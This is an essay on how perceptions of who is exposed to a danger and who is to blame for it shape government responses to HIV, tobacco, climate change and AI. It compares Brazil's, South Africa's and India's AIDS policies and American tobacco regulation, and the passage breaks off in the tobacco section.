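# How group identity and blame shape government action on new risks: HIV, tobacco, climate and AI

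## The question, the terms and the cases

Governments that face the same new danger, and know the same things about it, often respond years apart and by different means. Political scientists offer group identity and blame as two of the explanations. Brazil passed a law in 1996 that promised free drug treatment to people with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The South African cabinet approved a national treatment programme only in November 2003, although the country had one of the largest HIV epidemics in the world. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and restaurants in 2004. Austria, also a European Union member with access to the same medical research, did so in 2019.

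Ignorance cannot explain gaps that large. In *Risk for “Us,” or for “Them”?*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council from the first months of Covid-19, the political scientist Evan Lieberman recalled that health authorities quickly worked out how people could avoid catching HIV, and that governments and international bodies shared the knowledge widely. Acting on that knowledge was harder, because prevention costs money and requires people to change habits they would rather keep. Leaders and citizens weigh these burdens against a sense of danger that only partly follows the epidemiology. Lieberman grants that much else shapes the outcome, including party politics. The narrower question is how much the outcome depends on whom people associate with the danger: an out-group (people seen as "them" and not "us") that suffers or spreads it, an industry that profits from it, or a rival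 nation.

### Diffuse risks and state responses

HIV, tobacco smoke and climate change are diffuse risks, meaning dangers that are spread over many people, uncertain in size, and slow or hard to trace to a single event. A person can carry HIV for years without symptoms, and lung cancer tends to appear decades after the first cigarette. These delays leave much room to argue about who is in danger and who is to blame, whereas after a dam bursts, the victims are plain to see and an inquiry can usually establish who built it.

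A state response is what a government does about such a risk, measured by when it acts, how much it spends, how strict its rules are and whom they bind. These measures need to be assessed separately, because a government can do well on one and badly on another, and timing alone can make a weak response look strong. South Africa's HIV treatment policy came late. The United States Congress acted early on smoking, but its law was weak. The law required a health warning on cigarette packets from January 1966, less than two years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. The warning said only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the same law barred the states from requiring a stronger one on the packet.

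Governments can also target the wrong people. From 1987 to 2010 the United States kept out foreigners with HIV, although the virus was already spreading among Americans when the rule began. The policy was strict and came relatively early in the epidemic, but it did little for people at risk inside the country.

### Who suffers, who caused it, who must act

Perceived risk ownership is the shared belief about whom a danger belongs to. It has three parts. Perceived exposure is how likely people think it is that they or their group will be harmed. Causal responsibility is who people believe caused the danger, and political responsibility is who they believe is obliged to deal with it. The three parts often involve different people. For example, a waiter in a smoky bar breathes smoke produced by the customers and the cigarette company, and may look to the employer or parliament to get rid of it.

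The vocabulary comes largely from *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a book about drunk driving by the American sociologist Joseph Gusfield. He separated the ownership of a public problem from responsibility for it, and divided responsibility into causal and political. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later appreciation of the book, summarizes its argument that researchers and lawmakers traced car crashes to the moral failings of the "killer drunk" when they might have looked at social institutions or the physical surroundings in which people drive. Gusfield held that this was a political and ethical choice that the facts of the accidents did not require.

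Gusfield uses "owner" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Spinelli (2023), in *Interest in disinterestedness in the epidemiology of health systems and services*, explains that the owner of a problem is an authority whom others trust to say how the problem is possible, what to do about it and who should do it. In this sense, doctors own many public health problems, though they are neither the main victims nor the cause. Perceived risk ownership borrows Gusfield's distinction between causing a problem and having a duty to deal with it. It adds exposure to the risk, because a belief about who will suffer can move voters who have never thought about who defines the problem.

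There is some evidence that ordinary people's opinions depend on such judgements. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, a 1989 study, surveyed residents of Suffolk County, New York, before and after they watched videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. It distinguished responsibility for causing each problem from responsibility for treating it. On all four issues, these attributions affected opinion independently of party, ideology, knowledge and social position, and people tended to think badly of whoever they thought had caused the problem. The study covered only one American county and no slow-moving health or environmental dangers, so it supports the distinction better than it supports any forecast about governments.

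The political scientist Deborah Stone described politics as a contest between causal stories and sorted these into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates. In an accidental story, such as one about a hurricane, nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, someone knowingly does harm; the chapter's example is cigarette manufacturers who kept selling their product after they had evidence that it was dangerous. In an inadvertent story, a well-meant policy has unintended results, as when free-trade rules widened the gap between rich and poor. A mechanical story involves people who carry out another's will automatically, or things without a will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans" to have certain effects.

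Stone, quoted in Lawrence's *Framing Obesity* (2004), argued that anyone who names a cause is also choosing who will bear the burdens and who will escape them. Campaigners therefore fight over frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that stress some facts, causes or victims over others. Drawing on the sociologist Constance Nathanson, Lawrence lists four features of a health frame that make it easier to pass rules against powerful interests: people run the risk involuntarily, it threatens everyone, it comes from their surroundings rather than from within them, and somebody created it knowingly. The second feature concerns perceived exposure, and the others mostly concern cause. Lawrence thinks that advocates need a coalition and an opening in the political calendar as well as a good frame.

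*Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. If two assassins independently shoot the mayor, and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible. But people often treat blame as a fixed quantity, and the article reports that those who identify one culprit tend to excuse the others. Cigarette companies therefore benefit when everybody blames the smoker.

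Even so, policy does not always follow the prevailing story. *Measles, Media and Memory* applied Stone's categories to decades of American newspaper coverage. Soon after the vaccine arrived, journalists treated measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they wrote about parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without foreseeing the result. More recently they wrote about individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone classes this last kind of story as conservative, yet policy moved in the opposite political direction over the same period, as the federal government expanded its role in providing and overseeing vaccines.

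### Target groups and group loyalty

Causal stories concern the problem, while *Social Construction of Target Populations*, by the political scientists Schneider and Ingram (1993), concerns the people a policy is aimed at. A target population is the set of people whose behaviour a policy tries to change, and its social construction is the popular image of them, flattering or hostile. An elected official considering a measure has to anticipate how the group will react, given its votes and money, and whether everyone else will think the group deserves what it gets. Schneider and Ingram classify target populations into four types by combining their power and image.

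"Advantaged" groups, such as the elderly and business, are powerful and well regarded, and receive more benefits than their numbers or the policy's goals justify. "Dependents", such as children, have public sympathy but little power, and get too little help. "Deviants", such as criminals and drug addicts, have neither sympathy nor power, so officials can punish them without losing votes. "Contenders", such as the rich and big unions, are powerful but poorly regarded, so officials give them benefits quietly and impose burdens on them that are conspicuous but largely symbolic. A disgraced but wealthy industry seems to be a contender, which is a reason to check whether the rules made against it have any practical effect.

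Officials can also choose different targets for the same goal. Schneider and Ingram's example is infant mortality, which a government could try to reduce by giving health care to pregnant women at high risk, by cutting carcinogens, or by prosecuting pregnant women who use drugs. A group's public image can also change. When Schneider and Ingram wrote, some Americans saw people with AIDS as little better than criminals, punished through disease for their sins, but attention to infected children, haemophiliacs, heterosexuals and the basketball player Magic Johnson had made a kinder image possible.

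Robert Lieberman (not the Lieberman of the AIDS research) called the theory's account of policy and image circular in *Social Construction (Continued)*, an exchange with Ingram and Schneider. This complicates any test of the theory, because if a harsh law both expresses a group's bad reputation and worsens it, finding the two together does not show which came first. Ingram and Schneider replied that they meant to trace exactly this sequence, from image to policy design and then to how citizens see themselves and take part in politics. The reply is fair, but researchers still need evidence of a group's image from before the law. Such evidence was scarce for a long time. Schneider and Ingram offered their grid as a guess at how an official might place the groups, and Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, noted that nearly 25 years later nobody had systematically sorted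 real groups into the four types.

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, suggests why people might misjudge a danger according to which group it strikes. It holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, Dunham, Lieberman and Snell (2016) apply this to risk. They argue that people use group membership as a shortcut for interpreting new information, and try to protect their group's good name when they do. Suppose official figures show that a shameful disease is more common in one ethnic group than in another. Members of the first group have a motive to doubt or ignore the figures, since they can seldom leave the group but can easily deny the insult. Members of the other group have a motive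 to believe the figures, which confirm their sense that they are safe and respectable. On this reasoning, both groups can end up underrating their own danger. The mechanism depends on a social division that people already care about and a danger that carries some disgrace, so the theory gives less reason to expect denial where either is missing.

### HIV, tobacco, climate and AI

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in June 1981. Scientists isolated the virus in 1983, a blood test followed in 1985, and from 1996 combinations of drugs let patients live with what had been a fatal illness. People kept linking HIV to particular groups, even though officials repeated that it "knows no boundaries". Lieberman recounts in the SSRC essay that northern Muslims in Nigeria called it a problem of southern Christians, and that Americans associated it first with gay men and later with Haitians,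 Africans and African Americans.

Governments took longer to act on tobacco. Studies published in Britain and the United States in 1950 tied smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, but for years afterwards the industry could answer that smokers chose their own risk. According to Lawrence, research on second-hand smoke broke that defence by showing that smoking also harmed innocent people who had never smoked. Evidence of addiction then weakened the claim that smokers chose freely, and the companies' internal documents showed that they had knowingly sold an addictive product. In 1998 the largest American manufacturers settled with 46 states, and in 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a tobacco treaty.

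Climate change became a regular subject of international politics in 1988, when the United Nations set up its scientific panel on it. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. National policies diverged early. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, while in the United States the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap and trade emissions in 2009 and the Senate dropped it the next year.

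AI is the newest of the four. It had occupied specialists and regulators for some time before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and made AI a mass product. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The European Union adopted a general law on AI in 2024. People's concerns range from fraud and lost jobs to systems that escape human control, and experts disagree about how large most of these dangers are.

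AI resembles HIV more in the uncertainty of the early years, when people had to guess who was in danger, than in how its harms spread. HIV was in principle everybody's concern because an infection in one group could reach the next. A clerk who loses a job to software does not pass the loss on to a neighbour by contact. Some AI harms do cross borders easily, though, because software can be copied at almost no cost.

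AI resembles tobacco more closely in its producers, because a small number of well-known companies make the most advanced systems and a campaign can name them. But cigarettes have one use, while AI is used in search engines, weapons, medical software and homework, and many users benefit in ways they would be sorry to lose. In that respect AI is more like fossil fuel, which is also used throughout the economy, so almost any serious rule imposes costs on some group that has lobbyists.

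AI differs most from the older cases in how its industry has behaved. Cigarette companies denied the harm for decades, and large oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science. Leading AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe while building the technology they warn about, so their critics don't need leaked and subpoenaed papers, as tobacco's opponents did, to show that the companies knew of the risk. It is unclear whether these warnings make the companies look more culpable or more trustworthy. Stone's categories do not settle the question, because people can describe an AI disaster as a machine's malfunction, a well-meant mistake or a risk knowingly taken.

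The table lists the most prominent beliefs in each case. These beliefs varied between countries and changed a good deal over time, especially for HIV and tobacco.

| Danger | Who people think is exposed | Whom they blame | Who they think must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | At first gay men, drug users and foreigners; later an ethnic or regional group, or everyone | People with the virus; outsiders | Health ministries and foreign donors |
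| Tobacco | At first smokers; later bystanders and children too | At first smokers; later the manufacturers | At first smokers themselves; later legislatures and courts |
| Climate | Future generations and poor countries; increasingly everyone | Fossil-fuel companies, rich countries, consumers, large foreign emitters | National governments, jointly |
| AI | Workers, children, artists, or all of humanity | Developers, people who misuse the systems, a rival nation | Disputed between companies, national governments and, in the United States, the states |

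### Four views

Political scientists and historians have drawn four general explanations from these cases and from the history of international rivalry. The first, which Evan Lieberman developed from the politics of AIDS, is that governments act early and firmly when citizens believe a danger threatens all of them, and hold back when strong ethnic or racial boundaries make it look like another group's problem. The second, based mainly on tobacco, is that governments regulate hard once the public blames an industry for the harm or, in terms associated with Kersh and Morone's *Obesity, Courts, and the New Politics of Public Health*, once a "demon industry" replaces the "demon user". The third, which students of climate policy more often hold, is that organised interests decide the matter however it is framed, through distributive conflict, the struggle inside a country over who bears the costs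 of a policy and who gains from it. The fourth is that a rival nation makes governments act. In the case of AI, a race frame presents the technology as a contest with another country, usually China, that one side will win. On this view, that frame determines how fast a state moves and whether it spends on the technology or restrains it.

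## The view that governments act when a risk seems shared: HIV in Brazil, South Africa and India

Evan Lieberman's explanation of AIDS policy starts from boundary institutions. Gauri and Lieberman (2006), in *Boundary institutions and HIV/AIDS policy in Brazil and South Africa*, define these as the rules and practices that give group identities social and political meaning. Examples include a law that assigns every citizen a race and a party that draws its votes from a single caste. In *Boundaries of Contagion* (2009), Lieberman turned the idea into a general account of why some governments fought AIDS harder than others.

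If such boundaries are already strong when a new disease arrives, officials count the sick by group, as they count pupils and prisoners, and politicians and newspapers also discuss the disease by group. Some group is likely to have more cases than the rest at any given time. Social identity theory would suggest that people in the other groups discount the danger and see little reason to pay for clinics or give up habits they enjoy, while people in the group with more cases tend to deny it. The disease is especially shameful for them because ethnic prejudice so often involves ideas about dirt and moral worth, which a disease spread through sex and shared needles seems to confirm. The group's leaders therefore have a motive to dispute the figures or say as little as possible.

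That leaves a politician with few reasons to act. Voters at lower risk would be paying for others, while many at higher risk don't want their group singled out. If the higher-risk group is also poor and marginal, it may lack the means to press its case. Lieberman writes in the SSRC essay that budgets, prevention programmes and access to treatment tend to stall as a result. Where boundaries between groups are weak, the same epidemic can look like a threat to the whole country, and a government that spends money on it seems to be protecting everyone.

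The process can occur without accurate statistics. For a time in South Africa, according to the same essay, Black people called AIDS a white disease and white people called it a black one. Both groups could feel safe, although at least one was wrong about who was worse affected.

Lieberman blames the rules and habits that make group differences count in politics, and insists that diversity itself does no harm. Economists, by contrast, had reported in the late 1990s that ethnically diverse places tended to have worse public services. Brazil is very diverse, yet Lieberman thinks a sense of solidarity across its colour lines helped Brazilians see AIDS as a common threat. The distinction matters in practice because a government cannot change its citizens' ancestry but can choose how to publish health figures. Lieberman does not want officials to stop recording race, which can show where help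 is needed, but he asks them to do it cautiously and to consider how each group will take the news.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how reporting figures separately for each group can block a worthwhile policy, even if everyone is well informed and no one is prejudiced. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Lieberman.

In a hypothetical country of a million people, nine in ten belong to a majority who each have a 0.5% risk of catching a disease. The rest belong to a minority who each have a 5.5% risk, so the average risk is 1%. Each case does 20,000 units of harm, and a national programme would halve that harm at a cost of 60 units per citizen. The programme is a single package, like a network of laboratories, so the government cannot buy it for one group alone. Its value to each person is their risk of catching the disease multiplied by the 10,000 units it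 would save per case.

| Risk a person has in mind | Value of the programme | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| National average, 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Majority's own risk, 0.5% | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Minority's own risk, 5.5% | 550 | 60 | 490 |

People who know only the national average support the programme. Once the government publishes figures by group, majority members value the programme at 50 each, less than it costs them, and vote it down. Yet it would cost 60 million units in total and bring benefits worth 100 million, 45 million to the majority and 55 million to the minority. Both groups would gain if majority members paid 45 each and minority members 195, but few governments would charge a stigmatised minority more than four times as much.

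If shame leads the minority to reject the 5.5% figure and assume its risk is the same as everyone else's, its members also value the programme at 50, and the country rejects it unanimously.

So far the majority has judged its own interest correctly, and publishing only the average would win the vote by making most voters overestimate their own risk. But infection can spread between the groups, and the 0.5% counts only infections so far. The majority breaks even at a risk of 0.6%, which it would reach with 900 extra infections among its 900,000 members, or about one for every six infections in the minority. If there are more than that, the majority has voted against its own interest by treating a temporary gap between the groups as permanent. If a danger does not spread between groups, the majority's calculation stands, and only fairness or sympathy could persuade it to pay.

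### Brazil and South Africa

Gauri and Lieberman chose Brazil and South Africa, two countries they thought might be expected to behave alike. Both were large, very unequal middle-income countries with long histories of white domination, and both moved from authoritarian rule to democracy during the epidemic. But their racial boundaries differed. Brazil had no national system of legal segregation after it abolished slavery in 1888, and Brazilians came to describe skin colour on a scale of many shades. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 put each person into a racial category, and other laws used these categories to restrict where people could live and whom they could marry.

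HIV risk in Brazil was unequal. *The effects of social determinants of health on acquired immune deficiency syndrome*, a study of 28.3 million poorer Brazilians, found that race and skin colour were strongly associated with infection and survival. The boundary theory is about how people perceive a danger, so it is compatible with unequal risk, but the inequality does mean that Brazil's sense of a common threat was partly created through politics.

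The achievement took some years. Barros and Vieira-da-Silva interviewed 33 people involved in the response for *The genesis of the AIDS policy and AIDS Space in Brazil (1981-1989)* (2016). They found that journalists at first treated AIDS as a foreign problem, and that many people knew it as the "gay plague". When the dermatologist Valéria Petri identified the first cases in São Paulo in 1982 and 1983, some colleagues insisted she was lying. Doctors had long called homosexuality a mental illness, and gay activists tended to think AIDS was another medical lie meant to control them. Their reaction resembles the denial that Lieberman expects from an accused group, although this group was not an ethnic one.

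They soon changed their minds, partly because of what they heard from New York, and asked the São Paulo state government to act. In 1983 the state set up a programme under Paulo Roberto Teixeira, a public health doctor who had belonged to the gay rights group Somos. The federal health ministry began work on AIDS in 1985, the year military rule ended. One of its first measures was to present the disease as an epidemic that affected the whole population, to reduce the stigma on the groups with the most cases.

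Money and drugs came later. According to *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil*, public clinics started to supply antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV, in 1991. In 1992 the government and the World Bank approved a $250 million package for a new national programme, and the law of 1996 made free treatment a right. Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues (2007) report in *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* that about 180,000 people were receiving combination therapy by 2006, and that the life expectancy of AIDS patients had risen from an estimated 18 months to 58 months.

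South Africa's HIV epidemic began under apartheid, and people quickly came to see it in racial terms. Gauri and Lieberman cite a March 1987 Associated Press story headlined "Botha: Terrorists Bring AIDS to South Africa" and a January 1988 story about a resort where AIDS was used as a reason to exclude Black people. The country still had time to prevent the worst. Gow (2009), in *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, puts the infection rate before 1990 at under 1%. By 2005, almost 19% of adults had the virus.

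Thabo Mbeki became president in 1999. That year, under pressure to provide the drug AZT to pregnant women and AIDS patients, he announced that it was toxic and that the government would not supply it. He later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted garlic, beetroot and lemon juice as remedies. In July 2000 a manufacturer offered developing countries the drug nevirapine free for five years. One dose for the mother and one for the baby can protect the baby from infection at birth. Mbeki's government confined the drug to two pilot sites in each province until December 2002 (Harvard School of Public Health, 2008). It also held up $72 million that the Global Fund, an international financing body, had awarded to the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

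Lieberman's theory offers a reason for this behaviour. It expects leaders in a divided society to reject an epidemiological claim that they hear as a slur on their people. *Health Systems Research in a Complex and Rapidly Changing Context* reports that Mbeki thought a colonial legacy of racism had biased scientists towards concluding that Africans were responsible for the emergence and spread of diseases such as HIV. He preferred to name poverty as the main cause of the deaths around him.

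South Africa's cabinet finally approved a treatment plan in November 2003, and the programme started the next year. Gow's budget figures allow a comparison with Brazil's effort.

| | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Public supply of antiretrovirals begins | 1991 | 2004, apart from limited use to protect newborns |
| Government spending, 2001 | $204 million, on drugs alone | $40 million, on all AIDS work |
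| Government spending, 2005 | $414 million, on drugs alone | $321 million, on all AIDS work |
| People on treatment | 180,000 in 2006 | 206,500 in December 2005 |
| Share of those in need | Over 90% in 2009 | 21% in December 2005 |

The gap was widest around 2001, when Brazil spent five times as much on drugs as South Africa spent on AIDS altogether, although South Africa had roughly eight times as many infected people. By 2005 the spending comparison was much less favourable to Brazil. South Africa's AIDS budget had reached 0.13% of its national income, while Brazil spent about 0.05% of its much larger national income on drugs. South Africa was also treating more people. Its coverage was still far lower because its epidemic was much bigger, so part of the contrast between the two countries reflects the size of their epidemics.

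The size of the task does not fully explain South Africa's record, because neighbouring countries with epidemics on a similar scale did far better. In 2005 Botswana was treating 85% of the people who needed treatment and Namibia 71%. Gow adds that Botswana spent 2.07% of its national income on HIV that year. Namibia does not fit Lieberman's argument well, because South Africa ruled it until 1990 and imposed apartheid laws there too. Namibia is small, and foreign aid went further there, but its record suggests that a government could inherit rigid racial boundaries and still act quickly.

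### The cost of the delay

The best-known estimate of the deaths that followed from Mbeki's policy comes from Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*. They began with the United Nations' count of AIDS deaths for each year from 2000 to 2005. They then judged what share of patients the government could reasonably have treated, given falling drug prices and growing foreign aid. This share rose from 5% in 2000 to 50% in 2005, well below what Botswana and Namibia achieved. For each year, they subtracted the share of patients who received treatment, then multiplied the difference by the number of deaths to estimate the lives lost. In 2005, the difference was 27 percentage points and there were 320,000 deaths, which gives an estimate of 86,400 lives lost.

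Deaths over the six years total 334,300. In addition, 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not offer nevirapine widely. The death total depends on how much coverage is assumed to have been feasible. It falls to 226,800 if coverage could have reached at most 40%, and rises to about 503,000 if it could have matched Namibia's.

Nicoli Nattrass, a South African economist, reached a similar figure using a different method. According to the campaign site AIDSTruth, she estimated that South Africa could have prevented 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had provided drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. The comparison is useful because the Western Cape was in the same country and under the same national laws.

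Later work gives some reason to prefer the lower end of the range. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted their model to South Africa's death registrations and concluded that HIV killed far fewer adults than the United Nations had estimated. They estimated that adult deaths peaked at 231,000 in 2006, whereas Chigwedere and colleagues had used a figure of 320,000 deaths, including children, for each of 2004 and 2005. If fewer people were dying, earlier treatment would have saved fewer, but it would still have saved hundreds of thousands under most of the assumptions that Chigwedere and colleagues tried.

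### Other explanations for the difference

Many observers attribute these deaths to Mbeki. The political scientist Joshua Busby did so in *Part II on the AIDS Crisis and Learning from History* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that compared Lieberman's book with a memoir by Nathan Geffen of the Treatment Action Campaign, South Africa's main AIDS activist group. Geffen argued that Mbeki could impose his personal beliefs on the governing African National Congress (ANC), and that the party could impose them on the country because about two-thirds of voters revered it as their liberator. Busby found this explanation more persuasive than Lieberman's argument about ethnic boundaries.

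Lieberman had anticipated this argument, writing that leadership is an unsatisfying explanation because the cause and the effect are "so close that they are almost indistinguishable". Saying that South Africa responded badly because its president did does not explain why he did or why others let him. The objection is fair, and Mbeki's resentment of racist science is part of the answer. Busby replied that one can look for earlier causes without turning to ethnicity, by asking which political systems leave a leader unchecked. South Africa had independent courts and a free press, but its governing party had little fear of losing an election.

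A defender of Lieberman could answer that the ANC was so secure partly because South Africans voted largely along racial lines. But that answer makes the theory's mechanism less clear. The theory began with a majority unwilling to pay for a minority's disease, whereas in South Africa after 1994 the people most affected were the majority and had elected the government, a puzzle one reviewer of the book also raised. That leaves the theory relying mostly on shame to explain the South African case.

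South Africa had been slow to act under the white governments of the 1980s, and Nelson Mandela largely avoided the subject as president, so Mbeki's leadership cannot fully explain the delay. Lieberman's theory explains these earlier years better than a biography of Mbeki does. It explains the later change in policy less well, because racial boundaries had changed little by then, while the leadership had changed a great deal. After Mbeki resigned in 2008, and particularly under Jacob Zuma, the government reversed course and built the largest treatment programme in the world. Johnson and colleagues estimate that by 2014 treatment had cut adult HIV deaths by three-quarters from the number expected without it.

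Activism may also explain Brazil's response. *A Bourdieusian Approach to the Demobilisation of Brazil's AIDS Movement* credits the movement with a critical role in winning free treatment. Barros and Vieira-da-Silva describe two factors that do not depend on race. The first group affected in São Paulo was organised, well educated and well connected, and reform-minded public health doctors held key posts just as the disease appeared. Biehl (2004) writes in *The Activist State* that activists and officials later built the national programme together.

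South Africa had strong activists too. The Treatment Action Campaign took the government to the Constitutional Court over nevirapine in 2002 and won, and its campaigning helped to produce the treatment plan of 2003. Kadia, Dimala and Njefi (2022), in *Emergence of universal antiretroviral therapy coverage in South Africa*, describe the struggle as a conflict between a coalition that accepted the science and a coalition of dissidents. Lieberman's evidence indicates that knowing whether a country has campaigning organisations is not enough to predict what its government will do. Eduardo Gómez accepted this, though he criticised Lieberman's book on other grounds. South Africa seems to have differed from Brazil in how officials treated campaigners, fighting them in court rather than giving them jobs and grants.

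Lieberman drew the same conclusion about state capacity, which certainly mattered once South Africa had decided to act. Gow found that the government spent $313 million less than it had budgeted for the five-year plan, mainly because the provinces could not reorganise their clinics or hire staff fast enough. Fewer than half of eligible patients were enrolled by 2008. But weak administration does little to explain the earlier years, when the government was turning down free medicine.

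Brazil's early start may also have had lasting effects of its own. Gauri and Lieberman treated the date when each country set up a national AIDS commission, early in Brazil's epidemic and late in South Africa's, as a sign of its willingness to act. *Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* points out that such bodies do more than reveal commitment, because later governments find them hard to abolish. If so, a modest difference in the 1980s could have grown into a large one by 2000 without further influence from racial boundaries.

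It is debatable how early Brazil started, since some critics see no vigorous national programme before the World Bank's money arrived. Biehl reports that foreign specialists spoke of an "Africanization" of the Brazilian epidemic, which the government and the bank wanted the programme to undo. The appeal to solidarity at home therefore went together with a fear of becoming like Africa. A country can apparently unite against a disease while still thinking of it as a foreign one.

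Brazil's response to Covid-19 raises a further doubt. *HIV/Aids and COVID-19 in Brazil* (Galvão-Castro, Grassi and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the country's coordinated, scientifically informed campaign against HIV with its Covid response, which lacked central direction while the government denied scientific evidence. Brazil's racial categories were as fluid in 2020 as in 1985. Weak boundaries between groups may make firm action easier, but Brazil's experience with Covid shows that a president can still fail to take it.

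### India

Lieberman had developed the theory from Brazil and South Africa, so he needed another country to test it on. He chose India, where boundaries of caste, religion and language are strong and the law reinforces some of them. The constitution reserves seats in parliament for the lowest castes and for tribal peoples, and since 1956 state borders have mostly followed language. Lieberman therefore expected to find that people in India had talked about AIDS as the problem of particular groups and that the government had done relatively little.

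Lieberman reports in the SSRC essay that Indians called AIDS the "Mumbai" disease and spoke of it as a problem for particular castes. Many also saw it as foreign. In the late 1980s the head of the national medical research council proposed a law against sex between Indians and foreigners, although doctors had already found the virus among sex workers in Madras in 1986.

The government was slow as well. It created a national AIDS control organisation in 1992 with a World Bank loan, but did not offer free antiretroviral treatment until April 2004, and then only at a handful of hospitals in the worst-affected states. Brazil had made such treatment a right eight years earlier. India was slow even though its own drug industry made some of the cheapest antiretrovirals in the world. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per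 year, and other poor countries soon relied on Indian generics.

India therefore fits the prediction, but other theories lead to the same prediction. India was much poorer than Brazil, and tuberculosis and childhood infections were killing far more of its people than AIDS. Its HIV rate was also low. In 2007 officials cut their estimate of the number infected from more than 5 million to about 2.5 million, or well under 1% of adults. Brazil's rate was below 1% too, so a low rate does not prevent a country from acting, but Brazil's income per person was several times India's.

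How Indians perceived the disease is stronger evidence for Lieberman's theory than the late start, because poverty could explain a delay but would not lead anyone to name a virus after a city. Even so, the evidence fits the theory only loosely. India's routine surveillance sorted people by state, type of clinic and behaviour, with separate figures for groups such as sex workers and drug users, but not by caste. Much of the stigma fell on occupations, including sex work and long-distance lorry driving, that cut across the ethnic divisions in the theory. A single country cannot show how much of the delay was due to caste and how much to poverty, so Lieberman tried to separate the two by comparing Indian states, and then more than seventy countries.

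## The view that governments act when an industry is blamed: tobacco

Smoking was so common in the United States in the 1950s that few people could dismiss it as another group's danger. Nathanson (1999), in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, cites federal figures for 1955 showing that about seven in ten men smoked regularly, in both white-collar and blue-collar jobs. Yet Congress took only weak measures for decades after scientists tied cigarettes to lung cancer, contrary to what we would expect if governments act once a risk seems shared. Several scholars of tobacco policy have therefore looked at whom the public blamed.

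The political scientists Kersh and Morone start from the American habit of treating private behaviour as off limits to the state. Advocates who want to regulate such behaviour must persuade others that it has public consequences, so they have a strong incentive to demonise either the people who use a product or the companies that supply it. In a 2002 article on obesity, Kersh and Morone had listed seven triggers of government action: social disapproval, medical evidence, self-help movements, a "demon user", a "demon industry", a mass movement and pressure from interest groups. Whether users or companies are blamed affects the choice of law. If people smoke or overeat because they lack willpower, a government can lecture them or leave them alone, but if companies have manipulated them, it makes more sense to restrict advertising, tax the product and punish false claims.

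Nathanson compared the American campaigns against smoking and guns. She concluded that a health movement succeeds when it can describe a threat that is both socially and scientifically credible, mobilise a wide range of organisations, and challenge its opponent when the opponent is weak and political conditions are favourable. Innocent victims help make the threat credible, and a guilty industry matters mainly as a vulnerable opponent.

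Gun control met these conditions less well, partly because people did not agree on the danger. Researchers disagreed about whether guns in private hands caused more deaths than they prevented, and 42% of Americans told Gallup in 1993 that having a gun made a home safer. The National Rifle Association had also argued for gun owners' rights before gun control campaigners could make a rights argument of their own. Campaigners could point to innocent victims, and often spoke about children, but they had no large grassroots movement.

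If blame drives policy, American tobacco law should have been weak while people blamed smokers, and should have become stricter only after they began to blame manufacturers.

### The smoker's choice

According to Nathanson, the Surgeon General's report of January 1964 mattered because it put the federal government's authority behind studies that had been accumulating since 1950. The report contained no new research. The share of Americans who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41% in 1954 to 70% in 1970.

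Even health organisations left it to each smoker to weigh the danger. The American Cancer Society, which had run one of the main studies, announced in 1957 that it would give people the facts and let them decide. An official later recalled that its branches in tobacco-growing states feared losing donations and press coverage if it went further. In the early 1960s the society settled on the formula "The villain is the cigarette. The victim is the cigarette smoker," and would not attack the companies. The American Medical Association would not endorse the Surgeon General's report.

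Congress required its mild packet warning mainly because several state legislatures and the Federal Trade Commission were preparing their own. Anti-smoking campaigners of the time thought the law protected the industry more than it protected smokers. Between 1966 and 1976 Congress also exempted tobacco from five regulatory laws, including those on controlled and toxic substances. But a clause in the 1965 law that few people noticed gave campaigners a regular supply of official evidence by requiring the Surgeon General to report on smoking every year.

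The ban on radio and television advertising, which took effect in January 1971, fits the view less well because it restricted companies directly at a time when few people were attacking them. But the ban was less harsh than it looks. Since 1967 regulators had required broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared along with the advertisements.

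Smoking was already falling while officials were still telling people that the choice to smoke was theirs. The share of adults who smoked dropped from 42% in 1965 to 37% in 1970, according to the federal government's National Health Interview Survey, as millions of people quit or never started.

### Doubt and personal responsibility

The companies defended themselves by arguing that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful and also that smokers knew the risks and accepted them, though these two arguments were hard to reconcile.

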